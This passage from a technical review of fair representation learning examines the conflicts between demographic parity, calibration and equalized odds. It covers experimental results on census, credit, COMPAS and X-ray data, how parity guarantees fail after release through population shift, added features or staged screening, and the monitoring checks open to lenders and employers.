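If a score is calibrated within a group, its average in that group equals the group's base rate. A score computed from a representation that is independent of group membership has the same distribution in both groups, and so the same average. It cannot be calibrated for both if their base rates differ.

In the earlier loan example, the best score the bank can assign to code 4 is 0.55, which is too low for the men (0.7) and too high for the women (0.4). A bank that sets interest rates by this score would charge the men too much for their risk and the women too little. If the bank knew each applicant's sex, it could correct the score, but the corrected scores would no longer satisfy parity.

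### When aligned representations bring error rates closer

Some people care less about acceptance rates than about whether a model is equally accurate for each group. Zhao and Gordon give conditions under which aligning the groups' representations achieves this. For any predictor that uses Z,

|e₀ − e₁| ≤ n₀ + n₁ + TV + d.

Here n₀ and n₁ are the error rates of the best possible rule for each group, and TV is the total variation distance, as before. The last term, d, is how often the two groups' best rules disagree, measured in the group where they disagree less. If Z nearly determines the label and the same rule is best for both groups, then only TV remains, and reducing it brings the error rates together.

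These conditions are hard to meet when base rates differ. The share of people that a group's best rule accepts is within n of the group's base rate, and the shares that the two groups' best rules accept differ by at most TV + d. The right-hand side is therefore at least as large as the difference in base rates. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, the theorem cannot guarantee a gap in error rates smaller than 0.30.

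In the census experiment, the parity gap fell from 0.189 to 0.028, while the difference between men's and women's error rates fell only from 0.115 to 0.112. Error rates can match by coincidence, as they do in the loan example when the bank accepts 45 per cent of each group, but there all the men's errors are wrongful refusals and all the women's errors are bad loans.

### How large the conflict is on real data

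In September 2026, Parikh and colleagues tested these predictions on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They used fair normalizing flows to align the groups' representations, then checked the alignment with independent probes: logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three neural networks. For their main results, they enlarged the difference in base rates by deleting half the positive examples from the group with the lower rate.

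The table compares ordinary training with the flows. AUROC measures predictive performance as the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Data and label | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census), high income | 0.40 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.40 | 0.89 → 0.79 |
| Dutch census, high-level occupation | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.90 → 0.71 |
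| US communities, high violent crime | 0.43 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.28 | 0.85 → 0.67 |
| Taiwan credit, default next month | 0.07 → 0.01 | 0.08 → 0.14 | 0.75 → 0.68 |
| COMPAS, reoffending within two years | 0.21 → 0.02 | 0.15 → 0.11 | 0.71 → 0.64 |
| X-ray, edema | 0.15 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.84 → 0.83 |
| X-ray, cardiomegaly | 0.13 → 0.01 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.85 → 0.84 |

The conflict is clearest in the Dutch data. The flows hid sex almost completely, lowering the best probe's AUROC for sex from 0.77 to 0.52. But they also worsened calibration. Predictions for women were too high by an average of 12 percentage points with the ordinary model and 22 with the flows. The deleted examples explain little of the damage, since the flows still produced an equalized odds gap of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.71 at the natural base rates of 0.33 and 0.63.

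Part of the lost accuracy comes from the method used to achieve parity. When Parikh and colleagues aligned only the final score on the Dutch data, the parity gap was just as small, but AUROC was 0.81 instead of 0.71. An aligned score is itself a representation independent of the protected attribute, so independence did not require an AUROC as low as 0.71.

The equalized odds gap fell on COMPAS and on both X-ray tasks. As Parikh and colleagues increased alignment strength for edema, the gap fell from 0.088 to 0.019 and then rose to 0.048. For cardiomegaly, it fell from 0.070 to 0.010 and then rose to 0.051. This pattern probably arose because the ordinary model gave the group with the higher base rate too many positive predictions, even among people with the same label. Moderate alignment corrected that excess, and stronger alignment then pushed the error rates apart in the other direction.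 The X-ray flows left much of the information about sex in place, with probe AUROCs of about 0.62 and 0.64, so these results do not show how full independence would affect the gap.

The conflict between the criteria is mathematical, but its size in any one application also depends on the threshold the consumer uses. The table uses the threshold that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. At a threshold of 0.5, the equalized odds gap rose on the Dutch data but fell on the other four tabular datasets. Parikh and colleagues point out that on Adult, Taiwan credit and COMPAS the aligned models predict few positives at that threshold, which shrinks the gap without making them more useful.

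### Independence within each label class

Parikh and colleagues recommend a different requirement. Z should have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label:

P(Z ∈ S | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Z ∈ S | A = 1, Y = y) for every set S and each label y.

In lending, men and women who would repay must have the same distribution of codes, and so must men and women who would default. Every predictor that uses only Z then satisfies equalized odds, for the same reason that it would satisfy parity if Z were independent of sex.

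This requirement permits a perfect predictor. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) shows that it removes the lower bound on errors, and proves that no predictor on such a Z can have a parity gap larger than the difference in base rates. The gap is (t − f)(π₀ − π₁), and t − f cannot exceed 1. In the loan example, even a malicious bank is limited to a gap of 0.30, though that may be far more than a producer would tolerate.

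To train such an encoder, Zhao and colleagues use one adversary for each label. They also weight the two kinds of prediction error equally, because under equalized odds the difference between the groups' error rates is

|π₀ − π₁| × |false positive rate − false negative rate|.

If those rates are 0.1 and 0.2, the loan example gives a difference of only 0.03. On US census data, their method almost eliminated a difference of about 0.12, but accuracy fell because few people in the data had high incomes. On COMPAS, where the two labels are nearly balanced, the method lost less accuracy than the other fair representation methods they tried.

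Parikh and colleagues' main results for this alternative are as follows, again compared with ordinary training.

| Data | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.40 → 0.17 | 0.28 → 0.08 | 0.89 → 0.86 |
| Dutch census | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.05 → 0.03 | 0.90 → 0.89 |
| US communities | 0.43 → 0.40 | 0.20 → 0.28 | 0.85 → 0.85 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.07 → 0.04 | 0.08 → 0.01 | 0.75 → 0.75 |
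| COMPAS | 0.21 → 0.10 | 0.15 → 0.04 | 0.71 → 0.69 |
| X-ray, edema | 0.15 → 0.05 | 0.10 → 0.02 | 0.84 → 0.83 |
| X-ray, cardiomegaly | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.09 → 0.01 | 0.85 → 0.84 |

Predictive performance hardly changed, and the equalized odds gap fell on every dataset except the small communities dataset. However, the run-by-run figures in the paper's appendix show larger gaps, at 0.41 to 0.48 instead of 0.08 for Adult and about 0.12 instead of 0.04 for COMPAS. Parikh and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so the size of the improvement on the tabular data is uncertain.

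Their conclusion that there is no reason to prefer full independence is too strong for a producer who doesn't know who will use the representation. Independence within label classes requires labels, and it guarantees equalized odds only for the label used in training, so a Z aligned on repayment gives no such guarantee for fraud or employment. Independence within classes also has the advantage of surviving changes in the groups' base rates, but it still conflicts with calibration by group. It can also hide real differences within a class. If women with a disease tend to have more severe cases than men with the disease, equal distributions require the encoder to give some women the same codes as less severely ill men.

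### Why hiding group membership rarely improves accuracy

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) consider whether removing group information can make a model more accurate for everyone. They call an independent representation effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if it keeps everything in the data that helps to predict the label. They prove that no representation can be both if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

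A short argument gives the same result. Assume, as they do, that ordinary training keeps exactly what helps to predict the label. If Z is harmless, a predictor can compute the best possible score from Z alone. If Z is also independent of group membership, that score is independent of it too. Ordinary training would then have kept nothing that revealed the group, so the encoder had nothing to remove.

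In 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, Jones and colleagues found that an adversarially trained encoder never clearly improved accuracy for either group when training and test data came from the same source. It did the most harm where group membership was hard to predict from the images, perhaps because the encoder then had to remove features that also indicated disease.

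Hiding the group could still help if the training data contained a bias that was absent from the test data. Jones and colleagues created three such biases by altering half the positive cases in one group:

| Change to the training data | Effect of the adversarial encoder on unbiased test data |
|---|---|
| Blurred the images | Improved accuracy for the affected group when group membership was easy to predict |
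| Deleted the cases | Little benefit |
| Labelled the cases negative | Little benefit |

When group membership was hard to predict, the encoder made accuracy worse under all three biases.

### If the labels record past discrimination

Accuracy, error rates and calibration are all measured against the labels. If the labels reflect past discrimination, a prediction that differs from them may be right. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that when the test data share the bias of the training data, aiming for accuracy favors models that reproduce it.

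Suppose 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women are qualified for a job, but past managers marked half the qualified women as unqualified. The recorded base rates are then 0.6 for men and 0.3 for women. An employer that accepts exactly the qualified people satisfies parity and makes no actual errors, but its error rates for the two groups, measured against the records, sum to 0.30. The bound still holds, but the 0.30 comes entirely from the managers' mistakes.

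Biased labels are also a reason to prefer parity to equalized odds. If an employer accepts the 60 men and 30 women whom the managers marked as qualified, it meets equalized odds perfectly on the records but rejects half the qualified women. Requiring representations to be independent of group within each label class has the same weakness.

Parity fixes the number of women accepted but does not ensure that they are the most qualified. If the managers overlooked qualified women at random, a model trained on the records will still rank qualified women above unqualified ones, and the employer can accept the top 60. If the managers always rejected women who had taken time off to raise children, the model will rank those women last, and the employer may fill the extra places with less qualified women.

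In lending, the strength of this reply depends on what the label measures. If the label records whether an earlier loan officer approved the applicant, it may well reflect the officer's prejudice, and low accuracy against it is weak evidence of harm. A label that records repayment is harder to dismiss. In the Taiwan credit data, the label records whether a customer defaulted the following month, which does not depend on anyone's opinion of the customer. In the full data, 21 per cent of women and 24 per cent of men defaulted, so the bound on the summed error rates is only 0.03.

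Discrimination can still affect repayment. A borrower is more likely to default if she was charged too much interest or paid too little because of her sex. A bank also observes repayment only for the applicants it accepted. But a default caused by discrimination is a real default, and the borrower bears part of the cost. Someone may reasonably accept that cost to make access to credit more equal, but cannot treat the default as just a labelling error.

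The reply applies less well to diagnosis, because groups can differ in how often they have a disease for biological reasons. Parikh and colleagues give breast cancer in women and men as an extreme case. Suppose a disease affects 100 of 1,000 people in one group and 20 of 1,000 in another. Even a test that could identify every case would, if required to flag 60 people in each group, miss 40 patients in the first and raise 40 false alarms in the second. A positive diagnosis is also not a benefit to distribute equally, because a false one can lead to needless treatment.

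Medical labels can be biased, for example if doctors overlook a disease more often in one group or hospitals follow different practices. The labels in Parikh and colleagues' X-ray experiment are also imperfect, because they count uncertain findings as positive and blank entries as negative. But Jones and colleagues tested biased labels directly in their mislabelling experiment, and the adversarial encoder brought little benefit when measured against the original labels. Hiding the group probably stops a model from underdiagnosing that group specifically, but the false negatives remain in the training data and lower its predictions for similar patients in both groups. A hospital that suspects biased labels would do better to have specialists re-examine a sample of cases from each group and correct the labels before training.

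## How the guarantee breaks after release

After release, a representation's parity guarantee holds only while consumers judge the same population the producer tested, use no other information that reveals A, and apply one rule to everyone. The producer controls none of these conditions, and any of them can fail even if the encoder stays the same. Lechner and colleagues call the search for generally fair representations "basically a futile effort" because they consider a fixed population unrealistic. Their proof is correct if the population can change in any way, but some changes leave parity intact and others weaken it gradually.

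### Every useful rule fails on some population

Take any rule that approves some possible applicants and refuses others. Lechner and colleagues prove that its parity gap is 1 on some population.

The proof starts with a man and a woman who get different decisions. Such a pair must exist because the rule does not give everyone the same decision. If all men get the same decision, some woman must get the opposite one. If the rule approves some men and refuses others, any woman gets the opposite decision from at least one of them. In a population where half the people have the man's record and the other half have the woman's, the rule approves everyone in one group and no one in the other.

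A consumer can write such a rule for any representation that gives at least two people different codes, so no such representation limits the gap on every population. Any guarantee therefore has to be stated for a particular population. But the proof uses an extreme population, in which all the men have one record and all the women another, so it does not show how far the gap will move when the pool of real applicants changes.

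The triangle inequality gives a limit for smaller changes. Measure the change in each group by the total variation distance between its old and new distributions of codes. Then

largest gap now ≤ largest gap before + change among men + change among women.

Suppose the certificate was 0.05, and the women's codes have since moved by 0.10 while the men's have not changed. No consumer can then have a gap above 0.15.

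Lechner and colleagues also assume that a given record always gets the same code. An encoder that assigns codes randomly instead can offer some protection on every population. Suppose Z is a single yes-or-no fact about each person, which the encoder randomly gets wrong 40 per cent of the time. Then between 40 and 60 per cent of any group get a "yes", whoever applies, so approval rates based only on Z cannot differ between groups by more than 20 percentage points. But the same limit applies to any two sets of people, so a bank using only Z could not approve those who would repay at a rate more than 20 percentage points above those who would default.

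### When base rates change

A more ordinary change is that one group starts to repay more often. Suppose half the men and half the women have a certain code. Among women, 80 per cent of those who would repay have it, and so do 40 per cent of those who would default. With a base rate of 0.25, the share of women with the code is

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5.

Women's base rate then rises to 0.5, while women who repay and women who default each look the same as before. The share becomes

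0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

If nothing has changed among men, a bank that approves everyone with this code now has a parity gap of 0.1, up from 0, even though neither the encoder nor the bank's rule has changed.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, give the general formula. If a group's true and false positive rates stay the same, a change in its base rate moves its acceptance rate by

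change in base rate × (true positive rate − false positive rate),

which here is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. The better a decision separates those who repay from those who default, the more its parity depends on base rates.

Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a threshold classifier can satisfy parity at two different sets of base rates only if it is useless or the changes in base rates shift both groups' positive prediction rates by exactly the same amount. If the difference between the true and false positive rates is 0.4 in both groups, both base rates have to move by the same number of percentage points. Changing them in the same proportion does not generally preserve parity, although they remark that it does. If women's base rate doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 and men's from 0.4 to 0.8, a gap of 0.06 opens.

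A producer who can put a bound on how far base rates will move can also bound how much the gap will grow. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) prove in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* that the gap grows by at most the sum, over the two groups, of the largest possible change in each group's base rate times the difference between its true and false positive rates. In the example, if each base rate could move by up to 0.25, the gap could reach 0.2, but only if the two moved in opposite directions.

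Parikh and colleagues tested this kind of change on encoders trained with equal base rates. They kept the encoders fixed and deleted positive examples from the test data to widen the difference in base rates. In their Dutch census data, for example, the base rates went from 0.33 in both groups to 0.11 for women and 0.62 for men. The parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19 for encoders trained to make Z independent of A. It grew from 0.01 to 0.32 for encoders trained to make Z independent of A within each label class, while their equalized odds gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03.

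Fully independent representations probably lost less parity because they kept less information about the label. The experiment used three training runs per setting. Deleting examples leaves the records of the remaining positive and negative cases unchanged, as the formula requires, but real populations seldom change this way.

Chen and colleagues studied real changes in about 1.6 million US census records from 2014 to 2018, using classifiers that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Between states, characteristics such as race and working hours shifted much more than the income label did, but within a state over time, the label shifted more. A lender expanding into a new state should therefore expect a different problem from one that keeps using an old model.

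The bound for base-rate changes overestimated how much the parity gap grew between 2014 and 2018, but it was of the right order of magnitude. A different bound for moves between states, based on how much the mix of records had changed, was useful for parity only at some thresholds. The tests used classifiers with group thresholds, so the results indicate how much populations change but not how well an encoder withstands those changes.

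### Changes that leave parity intact

In a recession, the same kinds of people may apply for loans, but fewer of them repay. If their records are unchanged, so are their codes, and parity still holds at every bank that uses Z alone, because parity does not depend on the label. Predictions of repayment will be too optimistic, however, and equalized odds may fail.

Luo and colleagues make this point when they write that their guarantee can account for "label shift". The term is easy to misread, because Chen and colleagues use it for a change in base rates where people who repay and people who default each keep their usual records. If more applicants repay, more of them also have the kind of records that repayers usually have, which is how the gap of 0.1 arose above. A consumer worried about parity should therefore check whether applicants' records have changed, not just whether repayment has.

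Parity also survives a change in the relative size of the groups alone, because it compares acceptance rates within groups. Lechner and colleagues disagree, giving the example of a producer who builds a representation from a training file with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other. They argue that this representation cannot guarantee parity at a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants from those groups, because the ratio is different.

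Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove that a classifier satisfies parity exactly when its overall acceptance rate does not depend on each group's share of the population. If a classifier accepts 80 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other, its overall rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent as the second group's share grows from zero to 100 per cent. This drop of 40 percentage points equals the parity gap, so if the gap is zero, the overall rate does not change.

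The branch's applicants will usually still differ from the people in the training file in other ways. There are also so few of them that, if Z were exactly independent of group and the branch approved half its applicants, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.2 or more in one in 20 such branches.

### Records and rules that the consumer adds

A bank rarely works from Z alone, because it also has its own records. As shown earlier, two binary digits can each be independent of sex but reveal it as a pair. Suppose Z is the first digit, a fair coin toss, and the bank's records contain the second, W = Z XOR A, which equals Z for men and its opposite for women. By comparing the two, the bank can approve every man and no woman. Lechner and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that adding a feature can raise the worst possible unfairness from 0 to 1, and they also prove that adding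 a feature can never lower it. Their proofs concern equalized odds, but they note that analogous results hold for parity.

An encoder can create this problem with ordinary data. The normalizing flow described earlier subtracts $50,000 from men's incomes and $40,000 from women's, then divides by $10,000. Its output, Z, is independent of sex. If the bank also asks for income on its application form, it can multiply Z by $10,000 and subtract the result from the applicant's income, which leaves $50,000 for every man and $40,000 for every woman.

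The bank could have produced a gap of at most 0.38 from income alone, but it can produce a gap of 1 from income and Z together. This can happen without the bank intending it, because a model trained on both numbers will tend to find the combination if sex helps to predict repayment.

This happens because the encoder took sex as an input. The output of an encoder that takes only X reveals nothing new to a bank that already has all of X, but it can reveal something to a bank that has only part of X.

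Certificates from different producers do not cover their representations when used together, either. Two credit bureaus could each release a representation with a certified gap near zero, and a bank that bought both could still identify everyone's sex by combining them. The pair would be safe if each representation were independent of sex and the two were independent of each other among people of the same sex, but two summaries of the same person's finances are likely to be related.

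Even a bank that uses no other data can break the guarantee by varying its rule. Suppose one branch approves 60 per cent of its applicants and another approves 40 per cent, both using only Z. If 70 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women apply at the first branch, and the rest apply at the second, the bank approves 54 per cent of men and 46 per cent of women. The gap arises because the branch has become an added input to the decision. Loan officers who override decisions after meeting the applicant can have the same effect.

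### Earlier screens and intersecting groups

A representation that is independent of sex among all applicants may not be independent of sex among those who pass an earlier screen. Suppose the encoder gives a good code to 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, but an employer first screens applicants with a test that doesn't use the encoder. The men and women who pass may then have good codes at different rates.

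| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the test, of the 50 with the good code | 30 | 40 |
| Pass the test, of the other 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Good code, among all who pass | 50% | 67% |

Z is independent of sex among the original applicants, and the test passes 60 per cent of each group. But if an employer hires everyone who passed the test and has the good code, it hires half of the men who passed and two-thirds of the women who passed.

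If the first stage also decides from Z alone, exact independence carries over to the second stage, but approximate independence may not carry over well. Suppose all codes are equally common in both groups except two rare ones, which are distributed as follows.

| | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 4% | 1% |
| Women | 1% | 4% |

Suppose a representation assigns code 1 to 4 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women, code 2 to 1 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women, and every other code equally often to both groups. The total variation distance between the groups is only 0.03. An employer that shortlists everyone with code 1 or 2 shortlists 5 per cent of each group. If it then hires only those with code 1, it hires 80 per cent of the shortlisted men and 20 per cent of the shortlisted women. The overall hiring rates still differ by 0.03, but the gap at the second stage is 0.6. This matters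 for US employers because, under *Connecticut v. Teal*, rejected candidates can challenge a single stage of the hiring process.

Intersections of groups raise a similar difficulty. Here are the shares of applicants with a good code in four equal-sized groups defined by sex and age, when the producer has made Z independent of sex and of age separately but not jointly.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
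| Under 40 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 40 and over | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Half the men and half the women have the code, as do half of each age group, but within each age group the rates for men and women differ by 0.2. The guarantee for sex therefore also depends on the applicants' ages. If 80 per cent of the men and 80 per cent of the women who apply to an online lender are under 40, then 56 per cent of the men and 44 per cent of the women have the code, a gap of 0.12.

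Making the codes equally common in all four cells removes both problems, since mixing identical distributions always gives the same distribution. But it also loosens the certificate, because each cell contains fewer people. The sampling margin in the earlier three-code example was 0.055 with 1,000 men and 1,000 women. It rises to 0.077 with 500 people in each cell, and every further attribute divides the sample again.

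A producer who knows roughly who will apply could also use a test by Giguere and colleagues, described in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022). The test requires the future shares of demographic groups to be known, or known to lie within certain limits. It works much like FRG, but it is for a classifier, and the upper limit on unfairness has to hold for the future shares. Applied to the four cells above, such a test would reveal the danger of a younger applicant pool before release.

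### Equalized odds for two tasks

Equalized odds has a further problem even if the population never changes. Lechner and colleagues prove that when two tasks have different labels on the same population, and the groups' base rates differ on at least one of them, no representation can both allow perfect predictions on the two tasks and guarantee equalized odds on both for every predictor.

A consumer can use the perfect predictor for one task on the other. Suppose 60 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women would repay a loan, while half of each group would stay in a job for a year, and the two outcomes are unrelated within each group. A malicious employer who chose staff with the repayment predictor would accept 60 per cent of the men who would stay and 30 per cent of the women who would stay, which violates equalized odds.

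Lechner and colleagues overlook an exception to the theorem. If the two labels are exact opposites, such as repayment and default, a single digit can encode both, and every predictor built on it satisfies equalized odds. The theorem also assumes perfect accuracy, and they leave the question of how much accuracy a producer would have to give up to later work.

### How often the population is fixed and known

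Lechner and colleagues accept that parity is achievable when the population is fixed and the designer has access to it, but they object that these conditions rarely hold in practice. University applicants differ between institutions, programmes and years, and loan applicants differ between lenders, branches, dates and loan amounts.

In a few uses, the population is fixed and known. A bank reviewing the credit limits of all its existing cardholders has a complete list of the people it will judge, so it can encode everyone and calculate the largest possible gap exactly, with no sampling margin. More often, a bank has a steady flow of similar applicants. That population changes, but the bank can measure how, and a certificate that the gap is at most 0.05 is still useful if the maximum has drifted to 0.07.

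The objection is strongest against a general-purpose representation, such as a text embedding, released to consumers the producer doesn't know. Each consumer has its own applicants, so no single certificate covers them all. This is also the case in which a guarantee about every downstream predictor is most attractive. The guarantee covers unknown tasks on the same population, such as all the models that an insurer's departments might build for the same customers, but it doesn't extend to unknown populations.

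The exact premise holds in a minority of uses, and an approximate version holds in many more, provided someone keeps checking. Chen and colleagues argue that a fairness guarantee should always come with bounds on its robustness to change. A producer whose representation has finitely many codes can publish how common each code was in each group. Consumers can then calculate how far the frequencies among their own applicants have shifted.

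### Checks for consumers

| Check | Sign of failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Encode a sample of current applicants and certify Z again | Codes differ between men and women by more than the original certificate allows | A changed population, or an earlier screen |
| List every input to the decision, including overrides, and remove those that are not part of Z | Men and women with the same code have different approval rates | Added records, or different rules for different people |
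| Monitor approval rates at every stage, and in intersections of groups | A gap well above the certificate | Any of the above, or a group that the certificate never covered |

All three checks require A for at least a sample of applicants, and this data can be hard for a lender to obtain. Without it, the lender can still compare the overall distribution of codes with the published one. A difference shows that at least one group has changed, but opposite changes in the two groups can cancel out.

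Monitoring approval rates alone can miss faults that cancel in the same way. Let P(z) be the share of a group with code z, and r(z) the approval rate for people in that group who have it. With bars for the average of the two groups, the difference in approval rates between men and women is exactly

Σ r̄(z) [P_men(z) − P_women(z)] + Σ P̄(z) [r_men(z) − r_women(z)].

The first sum comes from differences in codes, and the second from different treatment of people with the same code. Suppose 50 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women have a good code, and the bank approves all the men with it, 80 per cent of the women with it, and no one else. The approval rates are 0.50 and 0.48, which are close only because the first sum, −0.09, nearly cancels the second, 0.11. The population has changed, and the bank is also treating women worse than men with the same code.

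A bank with few applicants takes longer to detect a gap in approval rates between men and women. If 200 men and 200 women apply each month and the bank approves about half, chance produces a gap of 0.10 or more about one month in 20, even if the true rates are equal. An alarm set at that level would detect a true gap of 0.10 only about half the time. With three months of data combined, the bank can lower the alarm level to 0.057 at the same false-alarm rate and would detect the true gap more than 90 per cent of the time. A bank that checks every month at the one-in-20 level has nearly an even chance of a false alarm within a year, so it should set a stricter level.

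Retraining on newer data does not replace these checks. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed models that predicted complications after surgery in 1.7 million cases at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. The models were trained on data from 2013 and evaluated every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Differences in performance by race and sex changed over time in both the original and updated models. When the differences were changing, updating reduced them in some cases and increased them in others. The study measured accuracy and calibration, not parity, but retraining an encoder can also change the differences between groups, so a new encoder needs a new certificate. Consumers also have to retrain their predictors, because the new codes do not mean the same as the old ones.

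Asiaee and Aryan offer a repair that keeps the original model and needs no new labels. In the earlier example, the bank observes that 60 per cent of current female applicants have the code. If 80 per cent of repayers and 40 per cent of defaulters still have it, the new base rate must be (0.6 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.5. The bank can use this estimate to correct its scores, then set a new threshold for each group. This restores parity only in that bank's decisions, and it carries the legal risks of group thresholds.

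*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, which concerns clinical tools, lists as unresolved whether and when a change in fairness should lead an organisation to pause a tool. For parity, a consumer can set the rule in advance by agreeing to stop automated decisions when the lower confidence limit on the gap exceeds the tolerance. Restarting only when the upper limit falls below the tolerance would prevent a month with a low gap by chance from ending the pause too early.
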